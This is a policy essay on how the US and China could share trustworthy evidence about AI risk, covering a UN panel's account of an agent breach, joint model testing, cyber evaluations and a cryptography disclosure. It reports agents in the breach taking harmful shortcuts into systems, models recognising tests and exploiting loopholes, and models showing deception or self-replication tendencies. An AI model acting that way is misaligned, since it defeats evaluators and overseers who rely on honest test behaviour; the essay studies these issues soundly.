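*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, by Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), disputes the panel's explanation of the breach. They argue that the system's developers gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical route and not a malfunction. The paper also argues that the panel turned a company's failure into a technical mystery, and that liability for companies would be justified without any theory about losing control of AI.

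Tucker and colleagues also object to passages such as the panel's statement that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the good of the group. The panel had explained that words such as "goal" and "try" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply a humanlike mind, but Tucker and colleagues think these passages go further than the shorthand allows. They are right about "willingly", which attributes a motive that nobody can observe. They are less convincing when they dismiss the agents' written reasoning as merely plausible text. Such text may not reveal a real motive, but it can still help predict what a system will do, and the intrusions happened whatever the agents wrote.

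The two explanations are compatible, because an agent may learn harmful behaviour in training and then have the chance to act on it because its developer neglected security. The panel mentioned the neglected security first and attributed the agents' behaviour to corporate choices about training and access. It also discussed civil liability, but noted that courts may struggle to establish what caused an accident and that losses could be too large for one firm to cover.

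The breach matters more to rival states if it came from the way developers generally train agents, because Chinese companies that use similar methods then face the same danger. If it came mainly from one company's carelessness, it is a matter for American courts, and Chinese officials have little to learn from it. Testing agents from several developers in both countries under the same security conditions would help show which cause mattered more.

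A related complaint concerns the July report. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares its definition of AI with earlier ones from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and from the European Union:

| Definition | The system's objectives | Its autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Humans define them | A feature of the design |
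| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit", with no mention of humans | Varies between systems |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit", with no mention of humans | A feature of the design |
| UN panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Varies between systems |

The panel describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that this wording hides the people who build the systems and that it will influence policy for years. He connects it to Bengio's warnings about systems that act in ways their designers do not expect, and thinks such warnings also advertise the industry's products.

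Most of the change in wording came before the panel existed, as the OECD had removed "human-defined" by 2023. A definition of a technology doesn't have to say who is responsible for it, just as a definition of a car doesn't have to mention the driver. Salvaggio quotes a passage in which the panel names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm. His concern would be more serious if governments copied the definition into a law or treaty without that passage, because a company could then argue that the system alone had acted.

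### How independent is the panel?

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel has not demonstrated its independence. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which has its roots in technology wealth) but not how much they gave or on what conditions. It also did not publish its members' interests or explain how it ranked its topics. They stress that this is not evidence of improper influence. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the group is unlikely to be hostile to the idea.

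The UN replies that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. It also says that the secretariat does not direct their work and that nobody at the UN reviews their findings. This answers one of the critics' questions, whether governments filter the text as they do at the IPCC. But the UN keeps the disclosures confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. So does the IPCC, though a standing committee reviews them. The European Medicines Agency publishes such declarations in a searchable database. Publication would suit the AI panel better, because rival governments have more reason than most readers to suspect hidden loyalties.

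The UN's defence is weaker on the secretariat. Oweke writes that governments did not want to give this role to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has policy aims of its own. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. The office's head, Amandeep Gill, was also the UN's nominee to the advisory panel of the safety report.

Tucker and colleagues make a stronger criticism of the evidence. The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on results from developers and groups close to them. Often there is nothing else to cite, but the panel could mark which findings depend on a company's own tests and which of them outsiders have repeated. An official in a rival country would then know which findings to treat with caution.

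The critics also think the panel favours frontier AI and catastrophic risks over the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. This does not describe the July report very well, since three of the eight main headings in its chapter on the evidence concern the concentration of AI or unequal access to it, and only one concerns agents. The criticism fits the briefs better, because the panel chose loss of control as the subject of the first one. Ressa said in July that members had also discussed a brief on children.

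The complaint about hidden disagreement is the most important one for a shared assessment. The General Assembly asked the panel to document where scientists disagree as well as where they agree. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its rules for reaching conclusions, present competing views and rate its confidence in each finding. Britain had asked for published procedures five months earlier. The brief did better on human extinction, stating that some experts consider it plausible while others dismiss it as highly unlikely.

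### Would more government control help?

The panel could have had a more political design. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested an advisory council that could add dissenting footnotes to the annual report and change its wording, if two-thirds of the council supported each amendment. This was meant to give the report more political support. If governments sat on such a council, no single government could block a sentence, unlike at the IPCC. But a majority could outvote the United States or China, and the outvoted country might then reject the whole report.

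Control over wording would probably not have won the support of the current American government. It had that control at the IPCC and decided to leave anyway, and it objected to the AI panel because it thinks the UN should not do this work at all. The case for government approval is stronger for China, which accepts the UN's role. If Chinese officials had approved the finding on open models, they would find it harder to ignore.

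Approval would also have slowed the panel. It published its brief about two months after the breach, while IPCC members have argued for nearly three years about a timetable. The United States and China were willing to deal with AI incidents directly, through the channel they announced in the same month as the brief, but their announcements did not define an incident. The panel could draft a definition without asking either government to accept its authority, and both governments could use the definition in their talks.

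## Testing AI systems in ways both sides accept

With a common definition of an incident, Washington and Beijing would know which accidents to report to each other, but they would still need tests that both trust to find out what a new model can do. Cold War seismologists used seismometers, which record ground movement in physical units, and could check the readings against an explosion of known size. AI tests have neither a physical unit nor a model of known ability to calibrate against, and their scores depend on which tasks the testers chose and how they ran the model.

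Testers can disagree by months about how far a model trails its competitors. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing office, evaluated V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen, V4 Pro roughly matched American models that were two months old. On its own tests, CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro matched GPT-5, an OpenAI model that was eight months old. Both sets of scores may be accurate.

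### Why honest testers disagree

The simplest reason two laboratories get different results for the same model is that they allow it different numbers of attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Suppose also that both laboratories have agreed to call a model dangerous if it completes more than half of such tasks. A laboratory that allows one attempt per task will report about 10% and call the model safe, while one that allows ten and counts a task as completed if any attempt succeeds will report about 65% and call it dangerous.

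A single-attempt score can't show how much further attempts would add. A model that always solves the same ten tasks out of 100, and never solves the others, also scores 10%, but it gains nothing from trying again:

| Attempts per task | Score if every task has a 10% chance | Score if the model always solves the same ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |

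If laboratories published the result of every attempt, anyone could calculate the score under a different scoring rule, but they would still have to decide which rule fits the danger. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can fail a hundred times without consequence, while an intruder in a company's network may set off an alarm at the first mistake.

A real case came up in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. They gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack once and reached step 17 on average. An official could truthfully say either that Kimi K3 can carry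 out the whole attack or that it usually fails about halfway. Ten attempts are also too few to rule out luck, since a model with a true success rate of only 3% would succeed at least once in ten attempts about a quarter of the time.

Giving every model the same number of attempts may not be fair either. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one full run at this network cost about $85 with American developer Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 runs of V4 Pro for the price of one run of Opus.

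Small choices in how a test is run also affect scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, it used a prompt that the developer recommended for mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores were 5–10% lower without it. On each of the three mathematics tests, the five models in the comparison were within four points of one another, so the prompt affected scores more than the choice of model did. CAISI also scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The joint British and American assessment scored the same model at 24% later that month.

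Test results can depend as much on a model's exact version as on which model is tested. UK AISI found that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at a simulated network attack that no model had completed before.

Safeguards create a larger gap. CAISI measured the abilities of American models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. A Chinese laboratory using the public versions might count refusals as failures and conclude that the American models were weaker. That conclusion would be accurate for ordinary users but would underestimate what the developers could do with the models.

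Leaked test questions are a more familiar problem, but leaks are hard to prove. On a public test of software repairs, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a software test whose tasks CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 60%. The wider gap might mean that V4 Pro's training data contained answers to the public test. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, had a similar drop, from 73% to 41%, so PortBench may just be harder and better at separating strong models from weaker ones. DeepSeek may also have picked tests on which its model did well. CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing the results, which rules out that kind of selection on its side, but DeepSeek can't inspect PortBench to check whether it is fair.

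Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. A model may therefore behave differently when it is being tested, whereas an earthquake is the same whether or not a seismometer is recording it. Repeating a test in a second country won't solve this problem, because a model that recognises the test may produce misleading results in both laboratories in the same way.

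Language and vague thresholds can also cause disagreement. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Chinese, so testers who each work in their own language could judge its safeguards differently. Thresholds are often as vague as the red lines that the Singapore contributors still want researchers to define. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons describe the right concern without quantifying it, so nobody can enforce them consistently.

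### The joint testing exercises

Some governments have tried to find these problems before they matter. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It has run three joint exercises:

| Exercise | Subject | Work on method |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A pilot test of one model | Members compared their methods and ran the model on two testing platforms |
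| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Members looked for a shared way to test across languages |
| July 2025 | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | Members worked on common practices for testing agents |

In the pilot, members wrote down how they had run the tests, then fixed errors in the code together. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the published findings concern this process rather than the model's scores. The pilot is therefore of little use for judging the model, but it was a sensible place to start. The Group of Scientific Experts also learned most from its early seismic trials by finding out why its data centres disagreed.

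Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). They also led the third, in which the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The published lists for both exercises name the same nine participants, which do not include the United States, though it belongs to the network. China took part in none of the three. The exercises can therefore show that countries on good terms can align their methods, but they have not had to deal with a participant that suspects the others of cheating.

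At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain became its coordinator. The network has since published lists of good practices and open questions, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes how it continued this work at a meeting in Seoul. China could use the published practices without joining, and Beijing may find a common method easier to accept than membership of a group that America's allies built.

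### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models in 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests, and the American models led on nearly all of them, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The gaps were widest in software engineering and cybersecurity.

For V4 Pro, CAISI combined its tests with a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The chance of success is:

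p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales ability so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would complete half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

This is a reasonable way to summarise many tests, but a single number doesn't show where each model is strong. V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, yet its overall rating was about 200 points lower. CAISI weighted five fields equally, and a tester who gave mathematics most of the weight would rate the two models closer together.

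Expressing the result as a delay makes it easier to grasp, but the delay changes with the tests:

| Chinese model | Tests | American model it resembled | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own choice | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
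| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, long cyberattacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

CAISI and UK AISI used different sets of cyber tasks and both placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which is good evidence for that comparison. But they are close partners, and neither had a reason to push GLM-5.2 to its limit. UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

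Beijing has other grounds for doubting CAISI. In a December 2025 evaluation, CAISI (2025) published a "CCP alignment score", which measures how often a model's answers match the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. American buyers may well want this information, but Chinese officials are unlikely to accept it as a measure of safety, and including it makes it easier for them to dismiss the cyber results. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's page of the same name, the office's duties include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. Careful measurements from such an office could still be correct, but a rival has good reason to want the raw data.

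Chinese responses to American claims have mostly been about motives. In July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government would investigate whether developers had copied abilities from American models by training on their outputs. A Chinese trade researcher told the state-owned Global Times that such claims reflected a "technological hegemony mindset". The article quoting the researcher, *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), also repeats a Xinhua report that evaluations put Kimi K3's overall level close to that of the leading closed models. A day later, CAISI and UK AISI reported that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models on cyberattacks. This finding doesn't contradict the Xinhua report, which was about general ability.

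Chinese media can also accept American numbers but reject the conclusions Americans draw from them. In September 2026 the Chinese website Huxiu carried a translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on the dangers of Chinese AI. The report put leading Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind American ones and recommended that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major release. The Chinese editors disputed the size of the risk and told readers that the report did not represent objective facts, but their headline presented it as a rare American admission of losing ground.

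### Chinese tests and risk frameworks

China's best-known official document on the subject is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 and the country's computer emergency centre released under the guidance of the internet regulator. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that its acknowledgements include many of the country's most influential technical organisations, so it is a fair guide to official thinking. Version 2.0 matched specific risks with technical countermeasures and called for a system of safety assessment. *AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026) covers a third version, which appeared in September 2026, and the regulator's warnings that month about loss of control and about AI in biology.

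The more detailed testing comes from research groups. Concordia AI and the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory use "red lines" for outcomes that no model should make possible and "yellow lines" as early warnings. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory applied them to seven areas of risk and placed models in green, yellow or red zones. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models reached the yellow zone for persuasion, and a few models trained to reason step by step reached it for deception or self-replication. The laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

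These results are from July 2025 and describe models that are now obsolete. An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added harder cyber scenarios but covered only five areas and left out biological and chemical risks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents another set of tests, which Yi Zeng, China's nominee to the panel advising Bengio's report, helped develop.

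Concordia AI tests American and Chinese models side by side. Its monitoring platform follows 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* lists the platform's four subjects as cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In July 2026 a new version of the platform showed risk scores several times higher than before, and multiple models were past a key threshold. Concordia AI applies one standard to both countries' models, which is an advantage over testing only a rival's models. But unlike CAISI, it can't switch off the safeguards on closed American models.

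The two sides' categories overlap considerably:

| Risk | Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 | Concordia AI's monitor | CAISI's successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes, under several headings | Yes | Not named |
| Persuasion | Yes | No | Not named |
| Backdoors and foreign influence | No | No | Yes |

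The American office lists its main risks only as examples, so the table doesn't prove that the office ignores loss of control. Still, the Chinese groups are more explicit about that risk. American researchers outside government also address it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) covers cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research, all of which Shanghai AI Laboratory tested.

Test results from the two countries agree most clearly on biology. Shanghai AI Laboratory could not rule out serious biological and chemical risk in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards that year because their own tests could not rule out that models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Testers in neither country had shown that a model would actually enable an attack.

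They also agree that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. CAISI warned of this for GLM-5.2. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the model's developer Z.ai published with Concordia AI in November 2026, says the same of open-weight models in general. It concludes that developers should set warning thresholds at lower levels of ability if they plan to publish the weights, because they can't withdraw the model later. This goes somewhat against the interest of Z.ai, which publishes its best models, though the framework also argues at length for openness. The lower thresholds complicate comparisons, because a Chinese tester could give an open model a stricter verdict than a closed one with the same score.

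The two sides broadly agree on which dangers to look for and on some of their causes, but they share almost no measurements. Shanghai AI Laboratory's zones, Concordia AI's risk scores and CAISI's points can't be converted into one another.

### What a joint test would need

A fixed protocol is the part closest to existing. CAISI runs AI agents with Inspect, free testing software from UK AISI. The international network used Inspect in its pilot, and the Shanghai report of 2025 cites it. American and Chinese laboratories could start from Inspect and agree on the model version, prompt, language, number of attempts, spending limit and scoring. They should also decide in advance when to throw out a result, which the seismologists of 1959 had not done.

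Access is easy for open-weight models and very difficult for the rest. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and a Chinese laboratory could do the same with any American model whose weights are public. But the strongest American models are closed, and their developers would worry about what testing might reveal to a rival. A joint test of open models would therefore cover much of China's best work but little of America's, and Beijing might reasonably ask for something in return.

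Both sides would also need sealed tasks, which no developer has seen. PortBench shows that one government can keep such tasks, and NIST is launching a programme to let researchers run evaluations in a closed environment. But if only one side held the tasks, its rival could not verify the results. Each side could instead write half of the tasks and exchange digital fingerprints of them, short codes that would change if anyone altered a task later. After the test, they would open the tasks and check them against the fingerprints. If a model did much better on one side's half, that might point to a leak, although the halves could also differ in difficulty. Opened tasks soon become useless for testing, so the two sides would have to keep writing new ones.

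Each laboratory would then repeat the other's work. CAISI has already done part of this by reproducing DeepSeek's and Z.ai's published scores on a public science test, to check that it had set up their models correctly. American and Chinese government testers have not yet published a joint replication. They could begin with one open-weight model and harmless tasks, such as translating software between programming languages. Because both would run the same weights, any difference in scores would come from chance or from the laboratories' methods. Similarly, in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union measured the same explosions.

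Singapore is the most plausible host. It helped lead the network's exercises, and scientists from both countries already work together there. The steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes Brian Tse of Concordia AI, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body that American developers founded), and an official of Singapore's digital regulator. But agreeing on research priorities is much easier than guarding two governments' secret tasks, and Beijing might object that Singapore belongs to the same testing network as Washington.

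Most of the tools for a first test of an open model are therefore available, but the two sides have not agreed to use them together. Such a test would be more convincing about what a model can do than about what it can't. If both laboratories watch a model complete an attack, neither can easily deny that it has the ability. But a model that fails may have needed a better prompt, and one that behaves well may have recognised the test. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has already found that the behaviour of Chinese models may differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", and a clean result from a joint test would not remove that suspicion.

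## Secrecy, export controls and research ties

A joint test would also require both governments to let tasks, models and results cross the border. They sometimes have good reason to refuse, because evidence that convinces a rival of a danger may also help it create that danger. Export controls, sanctions and fear of copying also block evidence, including some that would be harmless to share. But a good deal of evidence still crosses the border because researchers in both countries publish so much of their work.

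### When proof gives away too much

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model. One weakens HAWK, a new scheme for digital signatures, which show who sent a message. The other is a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish them at little risk.

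Outsiders can easily check the HAWK attack. They can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovers secret keys, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog. The AES result is harder to check because it only makes an attack faster. A computer can verify a formal proof of such a result, but experts may still have to check that the proof establishes the right thing.

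If an American laboratory broke a signature scheme that Chinese banks relied on, sending Beijing the code would prove the danger but also hand over the attack. It would be safer for Chinese researchers to create a new pair of keys, give the Americans the public key and ask them to sign a message, which should be possible only with the secret key. A valid signature would prove that the attack worked without revealing the method.

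Even this demonstration would reveal to Beijing that Washington could break the scheme. Chinese agencies would stop using it, so the United States would lose any intelligence it hoped to gather, and Chinese researchers would know where to look for the flaw. The demonstration also works only if the Americans can carry out the attack. If they had only reduced the time needed from a trillion years to a billion, they would have nothing to demonstrate, and an ordinary proof would reveal the method.

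Tests of AI models can cause similar problems. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and became part of the standing instructions for some models. A tester who shares a new technique like this gives the rival a better model as well as a better test. A scored test of a dangerous ability could also guide a developer who wanted to build that ability. And if one side's model passes a test that the other side's models all fail, the result shows how far ahead that side is and may persuade the other to spend more on catching up.

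### Which research rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of technical AI safety against four dangers of working with a rival:

| Area | Advances dangerous AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Lets a participant do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
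| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

They judge protocols and verification easier for rivals to work on than evaluations and infrastructure (such as shared software or computers), but they do not rank all four areas in order.

Protocols mostly record what everyone already knows, which is why they have the lowest ratings and usually produce little new evidence. One exception could be a common definition of an AI incident, which Bucknall and colleagues include in this area. It would let both countries count the same kinds of event without revealing any secrets.

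Verification is relatively safe when the two sides agree beforehand which claim to check. For example, confirming that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset reveals less than an open-ended search of the data. The Open Skies Treaty used this approach for military flights, allowing members to photograph one another's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. AI inspectors might still learn about a data centre's security while counting its chips, or a participant might hide a flaw in a jointly built tool to fake compliance later. The researchers suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

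Because tests of hacking or weapon-making draw on sensitive knowledge, rivals could start with safer evaluations, such as checking whether a model gives false or biased answers. But these safer tests would not answer the questions that worry governments most.

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they cover the dangers of cooperation but not its benefits. An area could therefore look suitable mainly because cooperation on it would achieve little. The paper dates from April 2025, before AI models were finding new attacks on cryptography, so its "moderate" rating for joint tests of cyber abilities may now be too low.

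The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. With AI, safety and ability are often harder to separate. For example, training models on human feedback made them both safer and more useful.

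### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Eight American technology companies publicly supported the call.

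A day later, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that his agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse refused to name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

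Anthropic (2026) then published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. The two companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". Someone in Beijing or Moscow who read all these statements would have known the following:

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models |
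| When? | "In recent months", with exact dates withheld |
| What kind of weaknesses are they? | Flaws in the underlying mathematics |
| Which algorithms do they affect? | Some in current use, but not the American post-quantum standards |
| How do the attacks work? | Withheld |
| How soon could someone use them? | No immediate threat, and no date given |

The NSA also published a list of encryption methods that operators should remove, including some that many websites use. The NSA listed them because the government had not approved them for its own use, so a rival searching the list for clues could not infer from a method's presence that the new discoveries affect it.

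The number of confirmations makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Britain heard about the discovery from the United States, and the companies coordinated their statement with the American government. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the White House then promoted the statement alongside one from the director of national intelligence. A suspicious government could treat all of this as a single American claim repeated several times.

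The companies' actions are better evidence. They had planned to replace their own encryption several years from now, and have moved that up to the first half of 2027. That is a lot of work for a bluff, and outsiders can check some of it by connecting to the companies' servers and seeing which encryption methods they accept. The NSA's warning also went partly against its own interest, since it spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. An agency that could secretly break a rival's encryption would normally want the rival to keep using it.

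A rival can therefore be fairly confident that the weaknesses exist, but it can't measure its own exposure. Without knowing which algorithm is weak, Chinese intelligence agencies can't work out which of their old messages are at risk, including any that the United States has recorded but can't yet read. They also can't tell how long Washington knew before it warned everyone else. The companies' assurance about American post-quantum standards is little help, because China is developing its own standards, which the public statements don't cover.

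Xinhua's *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026) relayed the NSA's warning from the agency's public statements. Chinese intelligence may know more, but ordinary Chinese companies had to rely on the same general advice as everyone else.

### Was it right to withhold the methods?

Withholding the methods was reasonable at first. Publishing them would have helped attackers immediately, while defenders could switch to stronger encryption without knowing the details. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and described it as "the domain of national security". If he is right, the most dangerous users would be other governments, so sharing the methods with a rival would defeat the purpose of the secrecy.

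But the secrecy may not last. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and they acknowledge in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Suppose a foreign laboratory has a 5% chance each month of finding the same attack. It would then have about a 30% chance of finding it by the end of June 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have finished switching, and more than a 90% chance by the end of 2030, Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems. Nobody knows the real monthly figure, but the example shows that secrecy gives much less protection to those who take longer to switch.

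Secrecy also caused confusion. Caputo and colleagues found that the mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was, and the price of bitcoin fell sharply. In *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, Segal (2026) observes that many people took the warnings to mean that current encryption was no longer secure, which the agencies had not said. He still thinks it is a good sign that the companies and the government coordinated, and hopes they will do so again.

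The companies could have given a rough estimate of the computing power the attack needs without explaining how it works. This would have helped banks decide how urgently to act. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays a report by the news site Axios that AI companies had told the NSA this. If the report is accurate, the threat depends partly on who has the most chips, and a rival would want to know how many are needed. There was also a case for keeping the estimate secret, because it would have helped attackers judge whether the attack was worth pursuing. The case for secrecy will be much weaker once the important systems have switched, but the joint statement set no date for publishing the methods.

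### Chips, copying and joint research

Governments also restrict evidence indirectly. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States controls chip exports with the explicit aim of protecting its lead in AI by limiting China's access to the most advanced chips. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) lists chip curbs among the issues facing Trump at the November 2026 summit, although American officials expected the talks to focus on an existing trade agreement.

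The United States can't easily exempt safety research from its chip export controls, because the same chips can test a model for dangerous abilities or train a more powerful one. But the controls make shared evidence harder to gather. A Chinese laboratory that is short of chips may be unable to repeat an American test that needs a lot of computing power. Chinese companies also have a reason to hide how many advanced chips they own and where they got them, which makes estimates of China's computing power less reliable.

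Export controls can block the instruments that rivals need to check each other, as they did with the seismic station the United States planned near Moscow in 1979. A similar mistake with AI would be to block harmless testing software because it is in the same category as something dangerous.

Fear of copying has grown too. On 8 September 2026, the NSA and two other American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their outputs, a method known as distillation. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of it, and that China called the accusation "groundless".

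If the accusation is right, American companies have good reason to limit Chinese access to their models. But someone who tests a model behaves much like someone who copies it, because both send it thousands of difficult questions and save the answers. Defences against copying could therefore also block Chinese safety researchers. Developers could approve particular testers and limit how they use the results, though an American company might struggle to find a Chinese tester that the US government would accept.

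Rules on research partners are another obstacle. Bucknall and colleagues note that universities may ask researchers to check foreign colleagues and their institutions against sanctions lists, and to consult an American list of controlled goods that includes encryption software. These checks make sense for military technology, but Bucknall and colleagues found that few of them consider the details of a particular technology. A university might therefore discourage a harmless study because of the partner's employer, or approve a riskier one because the partner was not on a list.

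American and Chinese researchers still had strong ties in 2022, the last year with complete data in the best available figures. China had overtaken Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and remained so five years later. But most American AI safety papers had no foreign co-author. The United States first imposed its broad controls on advanced chip exports in October 2022, so these figures can't show how the controls or the accusations of 2026 affected joint research.

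A later fall in joint papers could have causes other than the restrictions. China's AI industry has grown, so Chinese researchers may have less need for American partners. Companies in both countries may also publish less. A better test would compare the change in joint papers at Chinese institutions after they were sanctioned with the change at similar institutions that were not. Scientists may also avoid travel that nobody has banned. An AI researcher who feared being kept out of the United States, as the IPCC author Daniele Visioni did, might turn down a meeting in China.

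Past exchanges also show what both sides might lose. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that made large AI models much easier to train. Developers everywhere benefited from the design, but Chinese companies also gained from the laboratory's training and talent. The laboratory could therefore be cited as a scientific success or as a warning about China's progress.

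### What rivals can check without permission

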